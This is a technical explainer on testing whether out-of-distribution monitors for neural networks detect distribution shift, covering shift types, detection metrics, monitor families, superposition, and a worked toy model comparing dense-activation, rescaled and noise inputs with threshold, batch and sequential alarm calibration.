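# Testing whether a monitor notices distribution shift: dense-activation inputs, rescaled inputs and random noise

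## What a monitor measures and what it means to leave the training regime

A neural network learns from a finite set of examples, and its accuracy tends to fall on inputs that do not resemble them. Its training regime is the range of inputs it was trained on, together with the range of internal activity those inputs caused. Inputs can easily leave that range once the network is in use. For example, a vision system trained on daytime pictures may be used at night, or its camera may fail and deliver a black frame. The network still returns an answer, and classifiers in particular often return a wrong one with high confidence.

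A monitor is a separate procedure that guards against this. It computes a score from the network's inputs, internal activity or outputs, and raises an alarm when the score is unusual. Depending on the application, an operator may then take over, or the system may withhold its answer. Before relying on a monitor, people need to know which inputs trigger it. A direct way to find out is to feed the network inputs that are wrong in a known way. A tester can activate far too many features (properties of the input that the network represents internally) at once, multiply ordinary inputs by a constant, or replace them with random noise.

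### Two kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a network receives in use and those it received in training. A shifted input is also called out-of-distribution, or OOD. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, distinguishes two kinds of shift in the joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and labels Y. In covariate shift, the inputs change while the labels keep their meaning. In semantic shift, new categories appear, so P(Y) changes and P(X) changes with it. In the examples given in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024), familiar categories seen at night are a covariate shift, and a bicycle is a semantic shift for a system whose training labels included no bicycles.

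The formal definitions vary from paper to paper. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in P(X) between training and test while P(Y | X), the distribution of labels given the input, stays the same. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define semantic shift as a change in P(Y | X), whereas Yang and colleagues define it as a change in P(Y). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) adds label shift, in which the mix of labels changes but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same, and concept shift, in which the definition of a label changes.

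A monitor that works without labels cannot detect concept shift when the inputs stay the same. If a company changes its policy on which messages count as spam, the messages and the filter's internal activity can remain the same, and no score based on either will then change. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of models that estimate canopy height and elevation, makes this point about distances between internal representations. Such a distance measures how much a new input differs from the training inputs, so it can respond to covariate shift, but it can respond to a changed mix of labels only through the accompanying change in inputs.

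Researchers also disagree about which shifts a monitor should flag. According to Yang and colleagues, most work on OOD detection targets semantic shift, because people expect a classifier to handle a new style or new lighting, but it cannot correctly label a class missing from its list. They allow exceptions for high-risk uses such as medical images, and for game-playing agents that by design cannot transfer to another environment. Artificial test inputs fit this scheme awkwardly. A picture multiplied by 1.5 is a brighter picture of the same thing, which is covariate shift. An input with too many active features contains no new features, and random noise has no correct label. A monitor meant to report departures from the training regime should flag all of these, whether or not the network's answer is wrong.

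### A score and a threshold

*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) describes a detector as a function that assigns every input a single number. Whether a higher score means a more ordinary or a more anomalous input is a convention. *In or Out?* uses higher scores for ordinary inputs, while *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, uses scores that rise with the evidence of an anomaly. Under the second convention, the monitor raises an alarm when s(x) > τ, where s(x) is the score of input x and τ is the threshold.

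A tester can choose the threshold τ using only ordinary inputs, preferably ones not used to fit the monitor. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, set theirs so that 90% of correctly classified ordinary images raise no alarm; OOD benchmarks more often use 95%. The false alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs that the monitor flags, and the miss rate is the share of shifted inputs that it doesn't flag. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes this trade-off over all thresholds as the probability that a random shifted input gets a more unusual score than a random ordinary one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

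As an invented example, suppose the scores of ordinary inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of shifted inputs a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. The AUROC is 0.91, but a threshold of 1.64, which gives a false alarm rate of 5%, still gives a miss rate of 25%. If the operators can tolerate only 1% false alarms, the threshold must rise to 2.33, and the miss rate rises to 37%. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a dataset of 3.1 million images for OOD research, warns that an AUROC above 90% does not guarantee a low error rate at the threshold that matters. Its tasks include sorting almonds, where every false alarm wastes good product and every miss can let a contaminant through.

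Many OOD papers report FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. Despite its name, this is usually the monitor's miss rate, not its false alarm rate, because these papers treat ordinary inputs as the positive class. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) defines a true positive as an ordinary input that the detector accepts, and a false positive as a shifted input that it accepts. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) use the same definition in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. An FPR95 of 30% therefore means that when the monitor flags 5% of ordinary inputs, it misses 30% of shifted ones.

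Other papers use the opposite convention. *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes FPR95 as the rate of ordinary samples misclassified as OOD. Mittag and colleagues count anomalies as positive, so their figure is the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalies. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical imaging, also treats OOD samples as the positive class, but sets the threshold so that 95% of ordinary data is correctly classified. Taken literally, the false positive rate would then be 5% for every monitor, so the reported figure is presumably the miss rate again.

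With the invented normal distributions above, one convention gives 25% and the other 61% for the same monitor. AUROC avoids this problem because it is the same under both conventions. *OpenOOD* (2022) defines it as the probability that an ordinary example outscores an OOD one, on a scale where ordinary examples score higher. If the scale is reversed, the probability that an OOD example outscores an ordinary one has the same value.

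### Families of monitor

Monitors differ mainly in which part of the network they use. Rozumnyi and colleagues sort 21 detectors for image classifiers on this basis. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) use a coarser division between scores from the output and scores from the layer before it. They find that which kind is competitive depends on the geometry of the trained network's activity and the size of the shift. Since neither kind is the best default, a tester should expect to encounter any of the following.

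The simplest monitors use only a classifier's output confidence. The last layer produces a raw number z<sub>k</sub>, a logit, for each class k, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. The maximum softmax probability, or MSP, is the largest of these probabilities. A low value is the warning sign, so the score is

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(x), \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

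Bitterwolf and colleagues call MSP the standard baseline. Logit energy, −log Σ<sub>k</sub> e<sup>z<sub>k</sub></sup>, is computed from the same logits but also depends on their overall level, which the softmax discards. Adding 10 to every logit leaves all the probabilities, and therefore MSP, unchanged but lowers the energy by 10.

Distance monitors take the activity vector h of an inner layer, often the one just before the output, and measure how far it lies from the activity of training inputs. The Mahalanobis distance uses the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of that activity. In the squared form that Mittag and colleagues use,

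$$s(h) = (h - \mu)^{\top} (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} (h - \mu),$$

where the small term λI keeps the matrix inverse stable. The inverse covariance measures each deviation in units of the data's own spread. A deviation of 1 adds 100 to the score in a direction where training activity had a standard deviation of 0.1, and only 0.01 where it had a standard deviation of 10. The method works best when training activity forms a rough ellipsoid. Nearest-neighbour monitors drop that assumption and use the distance to the k-th closest vector in a stored set of training activity.

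Cosine monitors compare only the directions of codes. Karmacharya and colleagues take the cosine of the angle between an input's code and the mean code of the predicted class, average it over several layers, and raise an alarm when the average is too low. Changing a code's length without changing its direction does not affect this score.

Range monitors record which values each neuron took on ordinary inputs. Hashemi and colleagues describe one that fits a normal distribution to every neuron, separately for each class, and keeps the interval that holds about 95% of the values, roughly two standard deviations either side of the mean. The score is the number of neurons outside their intervals:

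$$s(a) = \#\{\, i : |a_i - \mu_i| > 2\sigma_i \,\}.$$

In a layer of 100 neurons, about five will fall outside their ranges on an ordinary input, so the alarm needs a threshold on the count. Because this monitor checks each neuron separately, it cannot detect two values that are each normal but never occur together. A box monitor addresses this by grouping the training activity into clusters and drawing a box around each. Pattern monitors are cruder because they store only which neurons were zero and which were positive. They raise an alarm when a new pattern is not close to any stored one.

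Reconstruction monitors use an autoencoder, a second network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder that learned only from ordinary data should rebuild ordinary data well and other data badly. With x̂ for the rebuilt copy, the score is the reconstruction error

$$s(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 .$$

The method can miss unfamiliar inputs because, as Mittag and colleagues note, an expressive autoencoder can also reconstruct some inputs of a kind that was not in its training data.

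A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, rewrites the activity of one layer as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In the version that Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, apply to language models, the code is z = ReLU(Wx + b), where the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, and the copy is x̂ = Dz, where the columns of D are the feature directions. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the code's entries, which drives most of them to zero. The active count, or L0, is the number that remain:

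$$s(x) = \#\{\, i : z_i > 0 \,\}.$$

The idea is that unusual activity takes more dictionary entries to describe. Suresh and colleagues also combine the error with the active features in a single score,

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{m} + \sum_i z_i \log \frac{1 - p_i}{p_i},$$

where m is the median reconstruction error on the training set and p<sub>i</sub> is the share of training examples on which feature i is active. A feature active on one example in 1,000 adds about 6.9 times its strength, and a feature active on half of them adds nothing. They call F an energy score, but it has no connection with logit energy. An active count is useful only if it can vary, which rules out the top-k SAEs that Karmacharya and colleagues use, because those keep only the k strongest entries for every input.

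### Features, superposition and interference

The dictionary of an SAE has many more entries than the layer it describes has dimensions. In one of their models, Suresh and colleagues use 4,096 entries for a layer of 512 dimensions. The reason for such sizes is the theory of superposition, which holds that a layer can store more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), at Anthropic and Harvard, developed this theory in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They treat a feature as a direction in a layer's activity. If feature i has strength f<sub>i</sub> and direction w<sub>i</sub>, the activity is the sum h = Σ f<sub>i</sub>w<sub>i</sub>. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles can grow exponentially with n.

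The cost of the overlap is interference. To read feature i, a later part of the network can project the activity onto w<sub>i</sub>. With directions of length 1 the result is

$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j .$$

The sum on the right is a false signal that the other active features add to the reading.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), contains an example small enough to check by hand. Three features lie in a plane with their directions 120° apart, so the dot product of any two different directions is −½. Feature strengths are never negative, so the network can pass each reading through a ReLU to remove negative interference. Shi and colleagues work out the cases of one active feature and of three equal ones; the other two rows follow from the same arithmetic.

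| True strengths | Raw readings | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 3, 2, 2 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |

The decoder recovers one active feature exactly and two at half strength. Three equal features cancel, so the activity is zero and no decoder can tell this input from an empty one. In the last row, an input with many active features produces the same activity as the simplest ordinary input, so no score that uses only this layer can flag it.

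Training can still produce such an arrangement, because the bad cases are rare when features are sparse. Density is the share of features active on one input, and sparsity is its opposite. If each feature is active independently on 1% of inputs, any given pair is active together on one input in 10,000. Shi and colleagues calculate the expected squared error for two features that share a single dimension by pointing in opposite directions. If each feature has value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the error is 2p². If one feature gets the dimension and the other is ignored, the error is p, so sharing is better whenever p is below one half.

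Elhage and colleagues observed the same trade-off in small trained networks with five features and two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network stored only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

Exact cancellation is unlikely in a layer with many dimensions, where interference behaves more like noise. For random directions in n dimensions, a typical overlap is about 1/√n, so k active features of strength 1 disturb a reading by roughly √(k/n). In 500 dimensions, five active features disturb it by about 0.1, which a network can filter out, and a hundred disturb it by about 0.45. It is unclear how far this applies to large trained networks, as Elhage and colleagues say of their toy models. But this estimate gives a concrete reason to think a network can fail on an input made entirely of familiar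 features.

### Why testers make their own shifts

When a monitor is tested on natural inputs, it is hard to establish that they are outside the training regime. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the test sets that researchers commonly pair with ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In three of the sets, more than half of the images showed an object from one of the 1,000 classes. If a monitor correctly raises no alarm on such an image, the benchmark counts this as a miss.

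Carefully checking whether images are OOD takes a lot of work, while multiplying an input by ten requires no annotators. Rozumnyi and colleagues began with 2,597 ImageNet images that earlier annotators had not assigned to any class. Two annotators judged each image, with a third joining them for the disputed ones, and they could confirm only 655 as OOD.

An artificial shift also has a known cause and a known size. Photographs from another source differ from the training set in subject, and perhaps also in camera or compression, so a tester cannot tell from an alarm which difference triggered it. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) recommends synthetic images because the tester can vary one factor at a time, such as illumination or blur. Mittag and colleagues give every artificial fault a known starting time and a severity between 0 and 1, and they compare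 the scores after the fault with scores from a clean run at the same time steps. Because the severity is known, a tester can look for the size of shift at which the alarms begin.

Failures on such inputs are easy to interpret. Bitterwolf and colleagues assembled 17 sets of simple synthetic images, which they call unit tests after the small checks programmers run on code. They suggest counting a test as failed when the miss rate exceeds 10%. Some detectors handle most single-colour images correctly but fail completely on black ones, a specific defect that a covered lens would expose. They sensibly exclude the unit tests from their summary averages because the images do not represent the variety of real photographs.

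Three kinds of artificial input test different ways of leaving the training regime. A dense-activation input has far more features active at once than the training inputs did. A rescaled input is an ordinary input multiplied by a constant, the scale factor, which changes its size but not its pattern. A noise input consists of random values without the structure of the training data.

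## Building the three test sets and setting the alarm

The tester has to record the training regime, then build each kind of shifted input at several strengths, then set the threshold on held-out ordinary inputs. After that, the tester runs the shifted inputs through the monitor, together with a control set in which nothing has shifted. A tester who runs the shifted inputs before choosing the threshold can easily pick one that makes them easy to catch. *Monitizer* (2024), which presents a tool for tuning and comparing monitors, warns that tuning a monitor to one kind of out-of-distribution input affects its performance on other kinds. A single monitor can also perform much better on one kind than on another. On a network trained to read handwritten digits, a monitor called GradNorm performed best on Gaussian noise and worst on inverted images.

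No published study seems to compare dense-activation, rescaled and noise inputs on the same monitor. A tester can instead make this comparison with a toy model, which is small enough to calculate in advance what a correct test should find.

### Recording the training regime

The tester runs a large sample of training inputs through the network and records four properties of the activity that the monitor reads. The active count (L0) is the number of features active on an input, and the norm is the length of the activity vector. The mean and covariance matrix describe where the activity lies and which dimensions vary together. The tester should keep the whole distributions of the count and the norm, because a threshold depends on the upper tail, which is hard to infer from the average.

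Estimating the covariance matrix takes the most data. A layer of 20 dimensions has 210 distinct variances and covariances, and a layer of 768 dimensions has 295,296. If there are fewer inputs than dimensions, the matrix has no inverse unless the tester adds a stabilising term. The tester also needs the mean and covariance to draw covariance-matched noise. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, an interim research report on a small language model, uses such noise because the model was much less sensitive to plain random directions.

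In a trained network, the active count is an estimate, usually from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested several SAEs on artificial activity with 3,200 known feature directions in 100 dimensions and about 20 features active at a time. Three types of SAE explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. The count from such an SAE may still respond to unusual activity, but the tester cannot treat it as the number of features in the input. It is safer to record the monitor's own readings in the training regime and check how much each artificial shift changes them.

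### A toy model with three shifts of equal size

The toy network of Elhage and colleagues takes a list of feature strengths f, compresses it into a smaller hidden layer h = Wf, and rebuilds it as ReLU(W<sup>⊤</sup>h + b). *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) uses a version with 100 features and 20 hidden units, which is also a convenient size here. In *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), an on/off variable determines whether each feature is active, and a uniform random number sets its strength. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the strengths range from 0 to 1.

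Suppose, then, that each of 100 features is active with probability 0.05, independently of the others, and that an active feature has a strength drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. An ordinary input has five active features on average. The average square of a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 is ⅓, so the expected squared norm is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert f \rVert^2 = 100 \times 0.05 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.67 .$$

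In the training distribution, each feature has mean 0.025 and variance 0.016, and the covariance between any two features is zero.

The tester builds three shifted test sets, each with ten times the ordinary squared norm. Raising the density to 0.5 gives 50 active features and a squared norm of 50 × ⅓ = 16.7. Multiplying an ordinary input by √10, or about 3.16, multiplies its squared norm by 10 and leaves five features active. Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ in each of the 100 positions has an expected squared norm of 100σ², which is about 16.7 when σ is 0.41.

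| Input set | Non-zero features | Strength of a non-zero feature | Expected squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 5 | uniform, 0 to 1 | 1.67 |
| Dense, density 0.5 | about 50 | uniform, 0 to 1 | 16.7 |
| Rescaled by √10 | about 5 | uniform, 0 to 3.16 | 16.7 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.41 | 100 | normal, half of them negative | 16.7 |

Matching the norms matters because size is the easiest thing for a monitor to detect. If a tester instead chose density 0.5, a scale factor of 2 and noise with standard deviation 1, the expected squared norms would be 16.7, 6.7 and 100, respectively. A monitor that measures only the norm would raise alarms in all three tests, and it would look most sensitive to noise and least sensitive to rescaling. The tester might conclude that the monitor had learned something about structure, when the ranking only reflects the choice of numbers. With equal norms,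 size cannot explain why a monitor does better on one test than on another.

Equal norms are not enough to identify such a monitor, because inputs in all three sets still have far larger norms than ordinary inputs. The tester also needs versions with the ordinary norm, made by dividing every strength by √10 for dense inputs and lowering σ to 0.13 for noise. A monitor that flags dense inputs at a squared norm of 16.7 but not at 1.67 was responding to size. Rescaled inputs have no equivalent version, since undoing the scale factor gives back the ordinary input.

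The three test sets match in squared norm only on average. The standard deviation is 9.9 for rescaled inputs, against 2.7 for dense inputs and 2.4 for noise, because a few large features vary more in total than many small ones. For a closer match, a tester can build one dense input and one noise input for every ordinary input and set the norm of both to √10 times the norm of the original. In this model, about six ordinary inputs in 1,000 have no active features. Rescaling leaves these unchanged, so no monitor can detect it, and the tester should drop them from the test set.

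Inputs with equal norms may also have different norms in the hidden layer. If the directions in W are random and of length 1, the squared norms stay equal on average over draws of W. In a trained network, though, the directions of many active features may reinforce or cancel one another. If the monitor reads the hidden layer, the tester should measure the norms there and adjust the test sets until those norms match.

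The toy model leaves out much of the structure of real data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger artificial model with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, of which 34 are active on average. Some features tend to occur together, and others form a hierarchy, in which a "golden retriever" feature can be active only if "dog" is, and "dog" and "bird" exclude each other. Switching on random features changes the number of active features and also breaks these rules, so either change could set off the alarm. To separate the two, the tester can build one dense set that obeys the rules and another that ignores them.

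### Ladders of strength and the threshold

Testing each kind of shift at several strengths, rather than just one, shows how strong it must be for the monitor to detect it. To match strengths across the three test sets, the tester can choose a ratio r between the squared norm of the shifted inputs and that of ordinary ones, then set the density to 0.05r, the scale factor to √r, and the standard deviation of the noise to 0.129√r. The density can't go beyond r = 20, where all 100 features are active.

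With the test sets ready, the tester turns to the alarm. As a simple monitor, take one that counts the active features directly and raises an alarm when the count reaches a threshold. The count k of an ordinary input follows a binomial distribution with 100 trials and probability 0.05. The false alarm rate for a threshold of 10 is therefore

$$P(k \ge 10) = 1 - \sum_{j=0}^{9} \binom{100}{j}\, 0.05^{\,j}\, 0.95^{\,100-j} \approx 0.028 .$$

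A threshold of 9 would give a false alarm rate of 6.3%, and a threshold of 11 would give 1.1%. Because the count is always a whole number, no threshold gives exactly 5%, so the tester should report the monitor's actual rate. The same formula with other densities gives the miss rates on the dense ladder.

| Squared norm relative to ordinary | Density | Missed | Scale factor | Missed | Noise σ | Missed |
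|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 45% | 1.41 | 97% | 0.18 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.2% | 2.00 | 97% | 0.26 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0% | 3.16 | 97% | 0.41 | 0% |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0% | 4.47 | 97% | 0.58 | 0% |

The monitor catches every input at a density of 0.5, but it misses 5.5% at 0.15 and nearly half at twice the ordinary density. Testing only at 0.5 would hide these misses, so most of the test densities should lie between 0.05 and 0.20, where the miss rate changes.

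Increasing the rescaling factor or the noise strength does not change how often the monitor flags the inputs. Multiplying by a constant leaves zeros at zero, so the monitor flags rescaled inputs exactly as often as ordinary ones, 2.8% of the time. (A real encoder with a fixed bias can behave differently.) Noise of any strength makes all 100 entries non-zero, so the monitor would flag even noise too weak to affect the network. If the monitor counted only positive entries, as an SAE's active count does, noise would give a count of about 50, and the monitor would still catch it every time.

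On a real network, no formula gives the distribution of ordinary scores, so the tester has to estimate the threshold from a held-out sample. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) sets the threshold at the ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉-th smallest of N held-out scores, where α is the target false alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 scores and a target of 5%, that is the 950th smallest score. A new ordinary input then has at most a 5% chance of scoring above the threshold.

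This probability is an average over all the held-out samples the tester might have drawn, and the tester has only one. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, explain that the true false alarm rate varies from sample to sample, following a Beta distribution. For 999 scores and a 5% target, it is Beta(50, 950), with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. For 99 scores it is Beta(5, 95), with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so a monitor set to 5% could easily run at 8%. They checked the theory on about 530,000 photographs of house numbers, divided into 53 calibration sets of 10,000. The 53 false alarm rates followed the Beta distribution almost exactly.

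A tester who has promised a maximum false alarm rate can build in a margin. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) sets a stricter threshold, so that the false alarm rate stays below the target with a chosen probability. With 999 scores, a 5% target and 90% confidence, the threshold is the 41st largest score instead of the 50th. This makes the miss rate somewhat higher at every level of every test set.

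These corrections help only if the held-out inputs resemble the inputs in use. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, monitored classifiers that screen prompts to language models for harmful content. Unless Leong reset the thresholds on representative traffic, the false alarm rate rose by a factor of 5.4 when a more varied mix of production traffic replaced the reference prompts.

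The tester can catch this sort of mistake with the no-shift control, a fresh set of ordinary inputs that goes through every step the shifted inputs do, including any saving, resizing or clipping of values. In the toy model, 1,000 control inputs should cause about 28 alarms, with a standard deviation of 5. If they cause 60, the pipeline has a fault or the threshold is badly set, and the tester can't interpret the results on shifted inputs until they find the problem.

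### Pooling inputs

The count alarm misses 45% of inputs at density 0.10 because the two distributions overlap. Ordinary counts average 5 with a standard deviation of 2.2, and shifted counts average 10 with a standard deviation of 3. If the shift persists, the monitor can add up the counts of several inputs. Over 20 inputs, the total averages 100 with a standard deviation of 9.7 for ordinary inputs, and 200 with a standard deviation of 13.4 at density 0.10. This widens the gap between the averages from about two ordinary standard deviations to about ten.

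With the alarm threshold set at a total of 130, about 0.2% of ordinary batches trigger a false alarm, and the monitor misses fewer than one in a million batches with doubled density. Lowering the threshold to 120 raises the false alarm rate to 2.5% per batch, close to that of the single-input alarm. The monitor then detects about half of all batches at density 0.06, a shift that adds one active feature per input.

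Pooling the inputs in a batch helps because it uses the size of every count, including the many that are slightly high but below the single-input threshold. Declaring a batch shifted whenever any of its inputs triggers the single-input alarm would cause too many false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 2.8% per input, a batch of 20 ordinary inputs has a 44% chance of at least one.

Pooling can also help a monitor that detects few shifted inputs one at a time. *TERMon* (2026) describes a monitor for small devices that flags only 4.9% of images of a kind its network was not trained on. The paper does not claim to detect individual OOD inputs, but notes that combining many results could still reveal a lasting shift. Whether this works depends on how often the monitor flags ordinary inputs. If it flagged 1% of them, a batch of 200 inputs would produce about two flags before the shift and about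 ten after it. Raising an alarm at six or more flags would then give a false alarm on under 2% of ordinary batches and miss about 7% of shifted ones. If the monitor flagged 5% of ordinary inputs, counting flags would not reveal the shift, because the rate would barely change.

Batching dilutes a shift that affects only one input. If one input in a batch of 20 has density 0.20 and the rest are ordinary, the single-input alarm detects it 99.8% of the time. The batch's expected total rises only from 100 to 115, so the batch alarm, set at 120, goes off in about a third of cases. Batching also delays the alarm until enough inputs have arrived. A monitor should therefore check inputs separately to detect isolated, severe faults and pool them to detect mild, lasting shifts. Many applications need both alarms, and the tester has to try each one on the kind of shift it is meant to detect.

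### Batch tests on trained networks

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) is an early, broad comparison of batch tests on trained image classifiers. It used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The method reduces each image to a short list of numbers, then tests whether those numbers have the same distribution in a new batch as in held-out ordinary images.

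Of the reductions tested, the classifier's own list of ten class probabilities worked best. For each class, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test measures the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions, which give the share of values below each level. Ten tests give ten chances of a false alarm, so the method raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/10. This correction is strict, but the separate tests performed about as well as tests on all the numbers jointly.

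They created shifts by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 100, and by rotating, moving and enlarging images by small, medium and large amounts. They also removed images of one class, made adversarial images (images with small changes calculated to mislead the classifier), and combined some of these shifts. The shift affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images, and the batches ranged from 10 to 10,000 images. The table gives the share of runs in which the best method detected the shift.

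| Shift | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, standard deviation 1 | 0% | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Noise, standard deviation 10 | 0% | 13% | 23% | 37% |
| Noise, standard deviation 100 | 17% | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| All types, 10% of images affected | 11% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| All types, 50% of images affected | 14% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
| All types, 100% of images affected | 26% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

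Shift strength, the share of shifted images and batch size can partly substitute for one another. Averaged over shift types, the method detected large shifts from 20 images as often as small shifts from 10,000, in 54% of runs. Diluting 1,000 shifted images with 9,000 unshifted ones lowers the detection rate from 84% to 66%. The figures for a single noise level appear to rest on about 30 runs each, so the 10% detection rate for the weakest noise is hard to distinguish from the 5% false-alarm rate that the test allows.

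They added noise to a picture that remained underneath, whereas the noise in the toy model replaces the input completely. Added noise suits a ladder well because it starts from an ordinary input and moves away gradually. Replacement noise has no such starting point, and even its weakest version lacks the structure of the training data.

In one control, Rabanser and colleagues compared MNIST's standard training and test sets, which researchers usually treat as two samples from the same source, and the method unexpectedly detected a shift. Many of the images it singled out were sixes. On average, the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. The shift was real, but it did not appear to harm the classifier. A tester who needs a true no-shift control should therefore pool the available data and split it at random instead of relying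 on a published split.

Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, adapted this design to a monitor that repeatedly checks the latest window of inputs. A KS test has to process the whole reference sample at every check, whereas their method summarises the sample once as ten confidence levels, each paired with a lower bound on the share of ordinary inputs that should reach it. The monitor computes the share of the window above each level, adds up the shortfalls below the bounds, and tests whether the total is statistically significant. With a simulated reference set of a million images, one check took under a thousandth of a second, compared with 95 seconds for the KS method.

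They tested windows of 10 to 1,000 images on three networks trained on ImageNet, using noise, rotation, zoom, adversarial changes and two sets of unusual photographs. On ResNet50, one of the three networks, their method had an AUROC of 0.95 for windows of 50 images, against 0.87 for the KS method. At 1,000 images both methods were close to perfect. For comparison, they also took two scores designed for single inputs and tested whether each score's average in the window differed from its average in the reference sample. Even with 1,000 images, these tests reached an AUROC of only 0.88 and 0.90. Comparing averages misses changes that cancel out, such as an increase in both very confident and very unconfident answers.

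The window method adds up only shortfalls, so it responds when the classifier becomes less confident. It misses shifts that make the classifier more confident, because these raise the shares above their bounds. A tester could find this gap by running the rescaled ladder, since larger activity often leads to larger logits and higher confidence.

The window length is a compromise because single observations are noisy while long averages hide local changes, as Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring Discounted Sum Properties*. Besides windows, they consider discounted averages, in which an observation's weight shrinks by a constant factor with every step away from the present. A backward-looking average with a factor of 0.905 has the same random variation as a plain average over 20 independent inputs. It reacts to a new shift at once, and the monitor has to store only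 one running number.

### Alarms that run continuously

A monitor in use tests repeatedly, so its false alarms accumulate. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent tests is 64%. To account for this, Leong ran 50 simulated streams without a shift through the complete monitor, recorded each stream's highest KS statistic, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those maxima. With windows of 100 prompts, the monitor detected 86.8% of the shifts without raising an alarm on the matching stream that had no shift, after an average delay of about 40 prompts. The shifts were severe, with mostly harmful prompts replacing harmless ones, and the threshold is valid only for streams as long as the simulated ones.

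Newer sequential methods limit the chance of a false alarm over a run of any length. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, describe such a monitor as a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that something has changed. Each bet must be fair, meaning that if nothing has changed, it multiplies the wealth by at most 1 on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α without a change is then at most α. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) gives the example of an alarm set at a wealth of 100, which has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely on a given stream.

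For example, the monitor can bet on the toy model's active count, multiplying its wealth by 10 when an input has ten or more active features and by 0.73 otherwise. On ordinary inputs the average factor is 0.028 × 10 + 0.972 × 0.73 ≈ 0.99, so the bet is fair. At density 0.10, 55% of inputs have ten or more active features, and the wealth typically triples with each input. If the shift is present from the start, the wealth passes 100 after about four inputs.

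The longer the network has worked normally before a shift, the longer the monitor takes to detect it. The wealth typically shrinks by about a fifth with each ordinary input, and after 100 of them it has fallen below a billionth. It must recover from this loss before the alarm can sound, so the same shift now takes about 26 inputs to detect.

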